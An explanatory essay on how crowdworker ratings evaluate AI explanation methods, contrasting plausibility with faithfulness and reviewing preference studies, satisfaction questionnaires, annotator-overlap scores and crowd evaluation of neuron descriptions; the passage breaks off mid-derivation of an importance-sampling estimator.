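# What Crowdworker Ratings of AI Explanations Measure

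## Explanations, raters and the difference between plausible and faithful

Explainable AI is the branch of machine learning that tries to explain why a model produced an output, or what some part of the model does. Most current models are neural networks with millions or billions of numerical parameters, and nobody can find the reason for a decision by reading those numbers. Researchers therefore build explanation methods, which are procedures that present some of the model's workings in a form people can understand. There are now many of these methods, and one quick and cheap way to rank them is to show their explanations to people online and ask which are good.

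Raters usually see one of three kinds of explanation. An attribution scores each part of the input, such as a word or a pixel, for its importance to the output, and is shown as a heat map or coloured words. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) gives the example of a fact-checking model that compares a claim about the Rodney King riots with a passage of evidence. An attribution there might highlight "Rodney", "California" and "USA". A free-text explanation gives the reason in ordinary sentences, often written by the model itself. For the same claim, it could read: "The evidence places the riots in Los Angeles County, which is the most populous county in the country, so the claim is true." A neuron or feature description is a short text about one unit inside the network rather than one answer. It names the inputs that activate the unit, for example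 "names of places in California". A neuron is a unit of the network as built, while a feature, in this usage, is a unit found by a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rewrite the model's internal activity as a few active units from a large set.

Most of the people who rate explanations are crowdworkers, who take small paid tasks on platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk and Prolific and usually have no training in machine learning or in the subject of the task. Researchers usually turn to lay people because the pool is bigger and they don't have to pay highly trained experts, as Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) explain in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*. For *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2022) paid 1,150 people on Mechanical Turk $1.40 each for five to eight minutes' work, and put the cost of testing one explanation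 method in one scenario at about $50.

Whether crowdworkers resemble the people who will use the explanations depends on the product. In *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026), 166 people on Prolific, aged 20 to 75, compared coloured words with short narratives as explanations of a fake-review detector. People who shop online are a fair stand-in for users of such a detector but would be a poor one for radiologists.

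### A classifier that trusts Dan

In an invented example, a company trains a classifier to sort film reviews into positive and negative. All the positive reviews in the training set happen to come from one enthusiast, who ends every review with "Five stars from Dan". The classifier learns to label a review positive when it has the sign-off and negative when it doesn't, regardless of the rest of the text. In a new review, Dan calls the acting "wonderful" and ends with his usual sign-off, and the classifier labels the review positive. One explanation method highlights "wonderful", while another highlights the sign-off.

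The model's answer depends on the sign-off, "five stars", and not on the word "wonderful". Deleting the sign-off flips the answer, while deleting "wonderful" leaves it unchanged. Most people would still prefer the highlight on "wonderful", because that is the kind of word that should determine whether a review is positive. "Five stars" is praise too, but few readers expect a model to rely on the sign-off instead of the rest of the review.

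*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process that produced the model's output. Some authors use "correctness" or "fidelity" to mean roughly the same thing as faithfulness. The highlight on "wonderful" is plausible but unfaithful, while the highlight on the sign-off is faithful but, to most people, implausible. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) still describes a plausible explanation as one that seems logical and coherent to its audience, whether or not it is correct.

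Fluency is how well an explanation reads, regardless of what it says. It matters most for free text. "The review is positive because it closes with Dan's usual sign-off" and "Positive cause: string, sign-off, Dan" have the same content, but raters will presumably prefer the first. Researchers do not always separate fluency from plausibility. Sun describes plausibility as whether an explanation appears coherent and understandable, a standard that a well-written falsehood can easily meet. Sun also lists fluency, clarity and coherence alongside factual correctness and helpfulness among the qualities that human raters commonly score. A single overall rating may reflect any mixture of these qualities.

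In measurement theory, reliability is whether repeated measurements agree, and validity is whether they measure what they are said to measure. Suppose 100 crowdworkers compare the two highlights and 90 choose "wonderful", and another 100 do the same a month later with the same result. The vote is a reliable and valid measure of plausibility, but it is not a valid measure of faithfulness. Hiring more raters will not change this, because they will still be judging plausibility.

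Wang and Wang (2022), in *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics*, constructed a case in which an exact explanation fails a test based on human annotations. They used a linear classifier of handwritten digits, in which a pixel's contribution to a digit's score is its value times its weight, so the exact explanation is easy to compute. Then they changed the weights on the top-left pixel until it contributed more than any other. The change raised the scores of all ten digits equally, so accuracy stayed at 79.51%. They evaluated the explanations with the Pointing Game, a popular test that checks whether the most important pixel falls inside a box that people drew around the object. The Pointing Game score dropped from 100% to 0, although the explanation was exact both times.

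One objection is that a pixel that adds the same amount to every digit's score doesn't affect which digit the model chooses, so a reader might reasonably want an explanation to leave it out. That objection doesn't apply to Dan's sign-off, which alone decides the output. In both cases, a test that rewards agreement with human expectations penalizes an accurate explanation because the model is odd, even though people want explanations in large part to discover such oddities.

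### Experts, lay people or nobody

Doshi-Velez and Kim sorted evaluations by how much they involve people, and researchers still start from their scheme. At the most demanding level, which they called application-grounded, experts do their real task using the explanations. For example, doctors diagnose patients, and the explanations count as good if the doctors catch more errors. For the film-review classifier, this would mean giving the explanations to the engineers who maintain it and seeing whether they discover Dan. This kind of evaluation gives strong evidence of usefulness, but it is slow and expensive.

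Human-grounded evaluation still uses people but simplifies the task so that lay people can do it. Most crowdworker studies belong at this level, which includes very different experiments. In one, participants see two explanations and choose the better. In others, they use an explanation to predict the model's answer, or to work out what change to the input would change that answer. Doshi-Velez and Kim described the choice between two explanations as a "basic face-validity test made quantitative". Face validity means that something looks right on inspection, which is close to the lowest standard for a measurement, so preference votes had a modest standing from the start.

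Functionally-grounded evaluation uses no human participants. The researcher picks a formal proxy for quality, such as how few words the explanation highlights, and computes it. Doshi-Velez and Kim thought this approach most appropriate once studies with people had already shown that the proxy was a good one.

*Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), a survey of methods for language models, later changed the scheme slightly, using human-grounded evaluation to mean usefulness to people and functionally-grounded evaluation to mean accuracy about the model. But who takes part in a test is a separate matter from what the test measures. Counting highlighted words involves no people, yet it doesn't measure faithfulness. It would favor the highlight on "wonderful" over the one on the sign-off because it is shorter. A crowd vote between two explanations involves many people, but it doesn't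 show that either explanation is useful to them.

### The case for keeping people out

Jacovi and Goldberg argued that tests of faithfulness should exclude three sorts of human evidence, including direct judgements of an explanation's quality. People cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful, because if they understood the model well enough to check, they would not need the explanation. Their ratings therefore measure plausibility.

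They also ruled out human gold labels. Annotators make these by marking the parts of the input that justify the right answer, and researchers score an explanation by how well it matches the marks. Annotators would mark "wonderful" in Dan's review and pass over the signature, so the faithful explanation would score nothing. The method has particular trouble with a model's mistakes. An explanation of a wrong answer should be as faithful as an explanation of a right one, but annotators only know what a sensible reader would have relied on.

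More surprisingly, user performance is also excluded, because an explanation can improve people's decisions without accurately describing how the model works. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate this with a thought experiment in which a system highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when the model is wrong. Users soon learn to trust the model when the highlights look sensible and distrust it when they see highlighted punctuation, so their decisions improve. Yet every highlight is false, since the model relied on none of those words or marks in particular. Users benefit because the explanation's plausibility correlates with the model's correctness, and any such correlation, however small, will raise performance a little.

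Their reason was practical. A convincing but false explanation may be worse than an obviously bad one if, for example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's real reasoning. Because every explanation simplifies the model and loses something, they wanted researchers to measure how faithful explanations are on particular tasks and inputs, rather than judge them simply faithful or unfaithful.

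The confusion they complained of persists. In the position paper *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) asked 34 researchers and practitioners how they had checked that their explanations were correct. Fifteen had compared them with expert knowledge. Five had not checked, but assumed the explanations were correct because they matched their expectations. These respondents treated plausibility as evidence of faithfulness.

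The argument seems close to decisive against asking crowdworkers whether an explanation of an ordinary model is accurate, since they have nothing to check it against. It is weaker when the experimenter knows the answer. Someone who planted Dan's sign-off in the training data can see when raters are wrong and measure how often. The argument also doesn't rule out every use of human participants. Jacovi and Goldberg themselves list, among the ways researchers test whether an explanation matches a model, an experiment in which people see an input and an explanation and predict the model's decision. The experimenter then compares their predictions with what the model did, without asking their opinion of the explanation.

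### An explanation has an audience

Explanations are meant for people. Colin and colleagues point out that a complete list of a network's parameters would be perfectly faithful but no use to anyone. A score that involves no people cannot distinguish this list from an explanation that helps. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) compare an explanation to a signal, which the sender cannot call understood until someone confirms receiving it and reading it correctly.

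Colin and colleagues also have evidence for the reply. They measured how much different attribution methods improved people's ability to predict an image classifier's output, in three settings, and compared the results with standard automatic scores for faithfulness. None of those scores predicted whether a method would be useful in practice, so a researcher who reports only a faithfulness score has not shown that the method helps anyone. Faithfulness may still matter, because the automatic scores have their own problems and a faithful explanation may be too complicated to learn from.

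The people who make this reply mostly want something other than ratings. Moshkovitz and colleagues call for tests with people that measure whether explanations improve performance on a task, not whether users find them plausible, satisfying or faithful. They think this matters especially for generative models, whose explanations can sound coherent while misdescribing what the model does. Colin and colleagues likewise warn that liking an explanation does not make a person better at predicting the model. The two camps disagree about whether people belong in the evaluation of explanations, but they agree that a crowd's approval is poor evidence of faithfulness. The thought experiment about punctuation also applies to the tests proposed in the reply, because better performance shows that an explanation is useful but not whether it is true.

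### How often researchers ask anyone

Only a minority of explainability papers report tests with people. Moshkovitz and colleagues used a language model to answer fixed questions about 617 explainability papers from three leading machine-learning conferences, nearly all from 2023 and 2024. Only 11% claimed to include a user study, while 56% claimed to test faithfulness. The share with user studies was 19% at a 2025 computer vision conference and 20% at a 2025 conference on language. These figures are rough, since the model's answers matched the researchers' own reading on 88% of a sample of 25. They also leave out conferences on human-computer interaction, where user studies are more common.

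Suh and colleagues found a far lower number, 128 papers out of 18,254, or 0.7%. They searched titles and abstracts for phrases such as "user evaluation", then read the papers they found. This search would miss a paper that mentions its crowdworkers only in the body, so 0.7% is best read as a minimum. An earlier review, *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), found that about one in five papers tested with users and a third offered only anecdotal examples.

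The studies that do involve people are often weak. In the position paper *Explainable AI Cannot Advance Without Better User Studies*, Pičulin, Petek and colleagues (2025) reviewed 607 papers with such studies. Most lacked a comparison with a baseline or with placebo explanations, which look like explanations but carry no information. Most also had participants and tasks unlike those in real use. Of the 128 papers that Suh and colleagues found, 13 did not report how many people took part. Many of the rest asked participants little more than whether they thought the output was explainable, yes or no, or whether the paper's own method was more explainable than a plainly worse one.

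## Studies that ask lay raters which explanation they prefer

In a preference study, a worker sees two or more explanations of the same output and picks the one they prefer. Researchers repeat this with many inputs and many workers, then rank the explanation methods by how often workers preferred their explanations.

In *How Can I Explain This to You?*, Jeyakumar, Noor and colleagues (2020) asked 455 participants on Mechanical Turk to compare explanations of four neural networks' predictions. The networks classified photographs, tweets, recordings of spoken words and heartbeats from an electrocardiogram (ECG). Each screen showed an input, the network's prediction and explanations from two randomly chosen methods, and participants voted for the one that better explained the prediction. They cast 4,970 votes in total.

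Five of the six methods mark parts of the input. Saliency maps and Grad-CAM++ compute heat maps from the network's internals, LIME and SHAP estimate how much each part contributed to the prediction, and Anchor looks for a few parts that are enough to keep the prediction the same. The sixth method, the team's own ExMatchina, shows the training examples whose activity in a late layer of the network is most similar to the input's. For a picture of a ship, for example, it shows several other ships. The table gives each method's win rate, the percentage of its comparisons that it won. A dash means the researchers did not test the method on that kind of input.

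| Method | Photographs | Tweets | Speech | Heartbeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExMatchina (examples) | 89.6 | 43.7 | 70.9 | 84.8 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 50.8 | – | 48.1 | 42.0 |
| LIME | 47.7 | 70.4 | – | – |
| Saliency maps | 39.4 | – | 46.1 | 40.4 |
| Anchor | 38.9 | 25.8 | – | – |
| SHAP | 33.7 | 59.9 | 34.7 | 32.8 |

A method's win rate depends on which methods it is compared with. Raters compared every pair of methods equally often, so each column averages about 50% however good or bad the explanations are. Grad-CAM++ looks mediocre on photographs at 50.8%, partly because one of the five methods it was compared with was ExMatchina, which won nearly all its comparisons. If Grad-CAM++ lost to ExMatchina as often as the other methods did on average, it won about 61% of its comparisons with the remaining four.

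Jeyakumar and colleagues thought heat maps did badly because they often highlight things that people consider irrelevant. A heat map for a photograph of an airplane might highlight the sky, when people would rather see the airplane highlighted. If the network did rely on the sky, the heat map was accurate but got fewer votes because it highlighted the sky. The study can't show whether this happened, because the researchers did not check which explanations were faithful.

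The heartbeat result is odd, since few lay people can read an ECG. The researchers knew this and gave participants the true label in that task's attention-check questions. Participants still chose the examples 85% of the time, presumably because anyone can see that two traces look alike. But similar examples can mislead people. For Dan's film review, ExMatchina would probably return other reviews with his sign-off. A careful reader might notice the shared ending, but most would see a set of glowing reviews and conclude that the classifier detects praise.

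The researchers warned that their results show which methods appeal most to people without knowledge of machine learning, not which methods are inherently better. The NeurIPS conference published the paper and a summary of its reviews, in which one reviewer objected that evaluating explanations is an ill-posed problem and that the study did not address this.

Some studies ask raters to rank several explanations instead of choosing between two. In *Directive Explanations for Actionable Explainability in Machine Learning Applications* (Singh, Dourish and colleagues, 2021), 54 Mechanical Turk workers played a loan officer and ranked three explanations in each of 15 cases. One explanation gave only the condition for a different decision, such as an income above $42,000. A second added a general suggestion, such as reducing debt, and a third added a specific one, such as paying off the car loan.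 The specific suggestion came first in about 50% of rankings, the general one in 26% and the bare condition in 24%. This result is useful to anyone who writes letters to loan applicants. But the researchers wrote the explanations by hand, and the suggestion about the car loan advises the customer rather than describing the model.

### GPT-3 against human writers

Raters can also compare free-text explanations from a machine with those from a person. In *Reframing Human-AI Collaboration for Generating Free-Text Explanations*, Wiegreffe, Hessel and colleagues (2021) tested explanations from GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI, against explanations written by crowdworkers. They took 250 items from each of three collections: CoS-E and ECQA, which explain answers to multiple-choice questions about everyday life, and e-SNLI, which explains whether one sentence follows from another.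 For each pair of explanations, three workers answered the question "Which explanation better explains the answer?" or called a tie.

For one question about what results from applying for a job, the correct choice was "being employed". The CoS-E explanation repeated the answer and the question in garbled form. GPT-3 wrote, "Applying for a job can result in being employed, which is a positive outcome." All three workers preferred GPT-3's sentence, which is grammatical but adds almost nothing to the question and answer.

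GPT-3 wrote its explanations after reading a handful of examples. When the examples came from the datasets it was compared against, raters preferred its explanations to those in CoS-E in 45% of comparisons, ECQA in 34% and e-SNLI in 25%. When the researchers wrote better examples by hand, these shares rose to 79%, 46% and 41%. The model was the same throughout, so the raters' preferences reflected how well it had learned to write explanations from the examples.

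Wiegreffe and colleagues also examined what raters were responding to. In a separate task, workers judged single explanations on grammar, factual accuracy, new information, relevance to the answer and a few other qualities, and said whether each explanation was acceptable overall. Acceptability correlated most strongly with grammar (0.31), less with relevance to the answer (0.22) and hardly at all with new information (0.05). These correlations are weak, and the researchers concluded that no single quality explains what people prefer.

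A further experiment suggests that much of the judgement depends on the explanation's text alone. The researchers trained a language model to pick, from five explanations of a commonsense answer, one that all three workers had accepted. The model succeeded 60% of the time, compared with 31% for random picks. A version given only the explanations, without the question or the answer, succeeded 47% of the time, achieving more than half of the full model's improvement over chance.

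The researchers gave GPT-3 the correct answer and asked it to explain that answer, so the explanations were not about its own decisions. In pilot studies, the researchers had found it hard not to mark down an explanation when they disagreed with the answer, so they used correct answers and told workers to pretend to agree with them. This made for a cleaner test of how well GPT-3 justifies an answer, but it could not test whether GPT-3 explains its own decisions faithfully.

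GPT-3 is far out of date, and newer models write much better. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper on models' explanations of their own answers, calls these explanations highly plausible. It attributes this partly to how researchers measure plausibility, which is mostly by human ratings or by similarity to human explanations.

### The Explanation Satisfaction Scale

Instead of a vote, many researchers use a questionnaire. The one that recurs most is the Explanation Satisfaction Scale, from Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *Metrics for Explainable AI*. Participants usually say how far they agree, from 1 to 5, with eight statements, which *Explaining AI Without Code* (2026) prints in full. The statements are that the explanations:

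- help the participant understand how the model works
- are satisfactory
- have enough detail
- seem complete
- tell the participant how to use the model
- are useful for the participant's goals
- show how accurate the model is
- help the participant judge when to trust it

Hoffman and colleagues defined satisfaction as the degree to which users feel that they understand the system. Users can feel this way and be wrong, for example by sincerely agreeing that an explanation shows how accurate a model is when it doesn't. Hoffman and colleagues hypothesized that satisfying explanations would help users form a good mental model of the system, which would lead to appropriate trust and better performance, and they proposed separate measures for each of these outcomes. Hein, Ullrich and colleagues (2025) followed this approach in *What kind of technology transparency do users appreciate?*, an online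 experiment with 293 people that measured satisfaction with text and graphics in two apps separately from the accuracy of users' mental models.

Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, say that the scale is widely used but lacks psychometric validation, the statistical work that shows a questionnaire measures what it should. Hoffman and colleagues had called the scale valid based on thin evidence. They asked 35 people at a meeting of explainable AI researchers whether each of nine draft statements was essential, useful or unnecessary for measuring satisfaction, and counted "useful" the same as "essential". Average agreement ranged from 0.43 to 0.60 across professional groups, on a scale from -1 to 1. The minimum in the guideline they cited was 0.50.

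Then they had eight students and junior researchers at one of their own institutes rate good and bad explanations of things like cruise control. The good ones scored 42.75 on average and the bad ones 30.00, a large difference but not statistically significant by the usual standard (p < .08). The researchers had written the bad explanations themselves, with too little detail, irrelevant facts and some errors. At best, the test shows that people are less satisfied with explanations deliberately made bad.

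They also dropped the draft statement that the explanation contains irrelevant details, because many people found it confusing. It was the only statement where agreeing meant being dissatisfied. The eight remaining statements are all favorable, so a participant who agrees with everything out of politeness or haste gets a perfect score.

The scale does better on reliability. Cronbach's alpha measures how closely people's answers to the different statements rise and fall together, with a maximum of 1. It was 0.86 in the original study and 0.91 in *Explainable AI for Well-Being Prediction From Lifestyle Data*, which used the scale to compare explanation formats. But one would also expect a high alpha if people formed a general impression and gave every statement about the same score.

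The fake-review study in *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026) gives some evidence of this. Its participants gave 996 ratings on six qualities, including satisfaction, understandability, trust and persuasiveness. Average satisfaction was 1.33, well above the test value of zero, and the individual scales were reliable. But satisfaction and understandability correlated at about 0.99. By a common rule of thumb, the satisfaction items measure something separate only if that correlation is below about 0.87. The researchers kept the two apart because earlier work treats them as different concepts, which they are, but these participants' answers hardly distinguished them.

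Satisfaction can also depend on the model's output instead of the explanation. People may like an explanation less when they think the prediction is wrong, so the well-being study included in its analysis the difference between the model's prediction and each participant's measured well-being.

Most researchers don't use a common scale. *Human-centered evaluation of explainable AI applications*, a systematic review, found that only 19 of 73 papers used an evaluation framework that another paper in the set also used, and four used the Explanation Satisfaction Scale. Most of the others used questions written for that study, so readers can't compare a 4 out of 5 in one paper with a 4 in another.

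### What the rater is not shown

In the usual study, the rater sees an input (*x*), an output (*y*) and an explanation (*e*), and brings some knowledge, taste and mood (*r*). The rating is therefore some function of these, *g*(*x*, *y*, *e*, *r*). Faithfulness depends on the process by which the model got from *x* to *y*, which the rater never sees, and a better questionnaire would not solve this more basic problem.

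Suppose the company with the film-review classifier trains a replacement on reviews by thousands of people. The new classifier relies on words of praise, while the old one relies on Dan's sign-off. Both label Dan's latest review positive, and an explanation method highlights "wonderful" for both. Workers rating either explanation see the same screen, so their ratings can differ only because the workers differ. The highlight is faithful only to the new classifier, but nobody could tell that from the ratings.

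The wording of the question changes what a worker's answer means. Workers can answer "Which do you prefer?" for any reason, including layout. "Does it support the answer?" is a question about the review, and a worker who says yes when the explanation is "wonderful" is right, since the word is good evidence that Dan liked the film. "Does it show why the model answered as it did?" is the question the researcher cares about, but the worker can only guess, most likely by considering what would have persuaded a person.

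Wiegreffe and colleagues have data that come close to testing this. They had GPT-3 explain the correct answers to a set of questions and separately asked it to answer the same questions. It got 51% of the commonsense questions right. When it got a question wrong, its explanation justified an answer it would not have given. Raters found these explanations as acceptable as the others (both groups averaged 0.5 on a scale from -1 to 1) but less relevant to the answer (0.3 against 0.7), so they were somewhat worse as arguments. On the sentence-pair task, explanations for the questions GPT-3 got wrong scored slightly higher on both acceptability and relevance. The researchers concluded that the explanations were not faithful enough for real use.

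The argument has exceptions. Raters can catch an explanation that is obviously impossible, such as one that cites the word "superb" when the review doesn't contain it. They can also judge explanations better if the researcher shows them more of the model's behavior. If a worker saw the old classifier label the same review negative after the sign-off was removed, they would have good reason to doubt the highlight on "wonderful". Similarly, people who rate a neuron description can check it if they also see inputs that activate the neuron.

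### Could ratings still track faithfulness on average?

Average ratings might be higher for more faithful methods, even though a single rating can't show whether an explanation is unfaithful. If most models rely on sensible evidence, a faithful method will mostly highlight sensible evidence, and raters will like its explanations.

Suppose the company has 100 classifiers, of which 90 rely on words of praise and 10 on a sign-off. One method always highlights what the classifier used. A second highlights the most flattering word in the review, regardless of what the classifier used. A third highlights words at random. Raters correctly rank the random method last. They see little difference between the other two on the 90 sensible classifiers, but they prefer the flattering word on the other 10, so the second method ranks first overall, ahead of the one that is always right. Votes and faithfulness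 are positively correlated across the three methods, yet the most faithful method loses because of the 10 classifiers that the company most needs to know about.

So a preference study may be useful for ruling out very bad methods but poor for choosing among good ones. Early evidence on how far this holds for real methods is mixed. Baer and colleagues, for example, found that ratings correlated with people's ability to predict an AI's decisions only when the explanations were fully correct.

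### Matching the words people highlight

Some researchers collect human judgements once and reuse them as gold labels, scoring each explanation by its overlap with them. Jacovi and Goldberg ruled out such labels as evidence of faithfulness. Reusing them is cheaper than running a new study for every method, and the same explanation always gets the same score.

*Towards Transparent AI* (2025), a survey of explanation methods for language models, describes one such score, Token-F1, as a measure of plausibility. It combines precision, the share of the explanation's words that annotators also highlighted, with recall, the share of the annotators' words that the explanation includes. If annotators highlight "acting" and "wonderful" in Dan's review, an explanation that highlights only "wonderful" has a precision of 1 and a recall of 1/2, for an F1 score of 2/3, and one that highlights only the sign-off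 scores zero. Another common score, intersection over union, divides the number of shared words by the number of words highlighted by the annotators, the explanation or both. It gives these two explanations 1/2 and zero.

The annotators know even less about the model than raters do, though these calculations look more objective than a vote. Annotators usually see neither the model's explanations nor its outputs, and may have finished their work years before anyone trained it. Because their highlights can't depend on how the model works, overlap with them measures whether an explanation resembles what a person would have said.

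*ICE* (2026) compared this overlap with a faithfulness score based on how the model responds when its input is changed. For language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, the correlation was within 0.04 of zero. The roughly 400 examples per model were enough to detect a strong relationship but too few to rule out a weak one. Sun found that highlights showing how stretches of text interact did best on most measures, but also found a trade-off between agreement with annotators and comprehensiveness, a test of faithfulness that checks how much the model's output changes when the highlighted words are removed. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) reports that training methods that made a model's explanations more plausible improved their faithfulness less consistently.

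Overlap has problems even as a measure of plausibility. Sen, Samory and colleagues point out in *What Human Rationales Tell Us about Machine Explanations* that some projects ask annotators for every word that justifies the label, while others ask only for enough words, and that the exact instructions are often unknown. In their example, an annotator highlights "not", "too" and "bad" in the sentence "He's not too bad". An explanation with "too" and "bad" gets the same score as one with "not" and "bad", although leaving out "not" reverses the meaning. On subjective questions, such as whether a remark is sexist, annotators may reasonably highlight different words. *From Plausible to Actionable* argues that a score should then accept several valid explanations instead of treating one person's as the standard. A rater who judges the explanation directly could recognize a good reason that the annotator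 had not thought of.

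## Crowd ratings of neuron and feature descriptions

A person rating a description of a neuron usually also sees some of the model's behavior. The researcher runs thousands of images or text passages through the network, records how strongly the neuron activates on each, and shows the rater the ones that activate it most. The rater can then catch a plainly wrong description, but most studies have shown raters too little of the behavior to tell a good description from one that is far too broad.

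### Ten images and a scale from 1 to 5

Bai, Iyer and colleagues (2024) ran a study of this kind in *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* to test their method, Describe-and-Dissect (DnD). In DnD, one model captions the images that most activate a neuron, then a language model summarizes what the captions have in common. The language model they used, GPT-3.5, is long out of date, but the rating task is typical of how researchers have tested such methods.

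Workers on Mechanical Turk saw the ten images that most activated a neuron and four descriptions, one from DnD and three from older methods. For one neuron, the descriptions were "blinds", "grid", "Red and white colored objects" and "monochrome patterns". Workers rated from 1 to 5 how strongly they agreed that each description "accurately describes most of the above 10 images", then picked the best of the four. Three workers rated each of 1,000 neurons from two image classifiers and earned 8 cents per response.

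On ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, DnD's descriptions averaged 4.15, and those from the runner-up, CLIP-Dissect, averaged 3.67. Workers picked DnD's description as the best 51% of the time and CLIP-Dissect's 23% of the time. The researchers excluded about a quarter of the responses from these figures because the description the worker picked as best was not among those the worker had rated highest.

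The test suited DnD because DnD describes a neuron by summarizing its most activating images, and workers judged whether the description fit images of the same kind. Bai and colleagues also admit there is no neutral way to choose the ten images. They ranked images by average activation across the picture, but think ranking by peak activation would probably have been better for MILAN, one of the older methods.

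Using human-written descriptions as gold labels worked even worse. Bai and colleagues tried scoring each method by how closely its descriptions resembled those crowdworkers had written for the same neurons. Labeling every neuron "depictions" would have scored higher than every method. They suspect the workers' descriptions were so noisy and inconsistent that a vague word came closest on average.

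### Why the task measures only recall

In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) treat a description as a prediction that the neuron will activate on the inputs that fit it and on no others. They prove that judging a description by only the most activating inputs measures its recall (the share of activating inputs that fit the description) but not its precision (the share of fitting inputs that activate the neuron).

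The proof is short. Let *A* be the set of highly activating images and *C* the set of images that fit the description. Workers look at the images in *A* and judge which of them are also in *C*, so the score is

|*A* ∩ *C*| / |*A*|

An image in both sets is a true positive (TP). An image in *A* but not in *C* is a false negative (FN), because it activates the neuron but doesn't fit the description. Every image in *A* is one or the other, so the score equals TP / (TP + FN), which is recall. False positives, the images that fit the description but don't activate the neuron, don't affect the score, and workers never see them.

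Suppose a neuron activates only on corgis. The researcher has 10,000 images, including 3,000 of animals, of which 500 are dogs and 20 are corgis. The ten most activating images are all corgis. A worker who sees them with the description "dog" will strongly agree that it fits, and it does fit those ten images. But 480 of the 500 dogs do not activate the neuron, so someone who relied on the description to predict activations would be wrong about those 480. The table shows how four descriptions of this neuron score on recall, precision, intersection over union (IoU) and correlation, calculated over the full 10,000 images.

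| Description | Images that fit | Recall | Precision | IoU | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| corgi puppy | 5 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| corgi | 20 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| dog | 500 | 1 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| animal | 3,000 | 1 | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0.07 |

Recall can't separate "corgi" from "animal", and precision can't separate "corgi" from "corgi puppy". IoU and correlation both put "corgi" first.

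Workers in the usual study rate the whole group of images from 1 to 5 instead of judging each image separately, so they might mark down "animal" because it is vague. Oikarinen and colleagues regard the group rating as a less precise way of asking the same question about each image, which seems fair. A worker choosing between "dog" and "corgi" would probably choose "corgi", but this would be a guess about the neuron. If the neuron activated on all dogs, and most strongly on corgis, the worker would see the same ten images and "corgi" would be wrong.

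Researchers have mostly measured recall because it requires labels only for the few images that activate the neuron most. Almost any better metric also requires labels for the other images.

### Sanity checks for 18 metrics

Oikarinen and colleagues then tested 18 metrics, some from earlier studies of neurons and some from general statistics. They took the labels for a neuron's correct description and damaged them in two ways. In the missing labels test, they erased half of the positive labels at random, which imitates a description that is too narrow. In the extra labels test, they doubled the number of positive labels by adding more at random, which imitates a description that is too broad. Either change should lower the score. They ran both tests on real neurons from vision and language models and on simulated neurons that matched a concept perfectly. A metric passed if its score fell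 noticeably for more than 90% of neurons in both tests.

Correlation, cosine similarity, IoU, the F1 score and the area under the precision-recall curve passed both tests. Correlation, for example, fell for more than 99% of neurons in each. Recall never fell in the extra labels test, and precision fell for only 46% of real neurons in the missing labels test.

Most of the failures happened because concepts are rare. In the corgi example, the description "unicorn" fits none of the images, yet its accuracy is 99.8% because it correctly predicts that the neuron will stay inactive on 9,980 of the 10,000 images. "Dog" gets 95.2%, so accuracy ranks a useless description above a partly correct one. Another popular metric, AUC, is the chance that a random activating image fits the description better than a random inactive one, with ties counting half. "Dog" has an AUC of 0.98 out of 1. For simulated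 neurons that activated on at least a tenth of inputs, every metric except recall passed the extra labels test. But many units activate far less often, especially sparse autoencoder features.

Adding random inputs to the most activating ones doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Correlation failed the extra labels test when the researchers calculated it on a sample of half top-activating and half random inputs, a mixture also used in some automated scoring of descriptions.

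Because real descriptions are not wrong at random, Oikarinen and colleagues repeated the extra labels test with real broader categories. The results were nearly identical. They also tried the metrics on neurons with known meanings, mostly in the final layer of a classifier, where each neuron stands for one class. They measured how well each metric ranked correct descriptions above incorrect ones, with 1 as a perfect score. Correlation scored highest at 0.88, and recall scored 0.67. The researchers warn that neurons in hidden layers may be different, and that passing their sanity checks is only a minimum requirement.

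### A crowd study built around correlation

The same group later redesigned the crowd study. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) asked workers to label images instead of rating descriptions. Each task showed 15 images and an instruction such as "Select all the images that contain: ground beetle". Workers could look up what a ground beetle was if they didn't know, and they didn't need to know anything about neurons.

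The researchers then compared the labels with the neuron's activations. Let *a*(*x*) be the neuron's activation on image *x* and *c*(*x*) the label, which is 1 if the image contains the concept and 0 if it doesn't. After standardizing both, by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation, the correlation is the average of their product over all images:

ρ = mean of *a*(*x*) · *c*(*x*)

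Collecting labels costs far more than computing activations. The researchers used the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a standard collection of labeled photographs. At $0.004 per label and three workers per image, labeling every image for one description would cost about $600.

Labeling a small random sample would be cheaper but would rarely work. ImageNet has 50 validation images for each of its 1,000 classes, so a sample of 90 images has about a 91% chance of including none from a given class. All the correct labels would then be 0, and the correlation would be undefined.

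The solution was importance sampling, which means drawing some images more often than others and correcting for this afterwards. In theory, the estimate varies least when the chance of drawing an image is proportional to the size of *a*(*x*) · *c*(*x*). The researchers could not calculate this, since *c*(*x*) is what they were paying workers to find out. They replaced it with a rough guess, *s*(*x*), from SigLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a piece of text. The chance of drawing an image was then

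*q*(*x*) ∝ |*a*(*x*) · *s*(*x*) + 0.001|

with *s*(*x*) standardized too. The small constant is there so that every image has some chance of selection. With *p*(*x*) = 1/50,000 for the chance under ordinary random sampling, the estimate from *n* labeled images is

ρ̂ = (1/*n*) · Σ [*p*(*x*) / *q*(*x*)] · *a*(*x*) · *c*(*x*)

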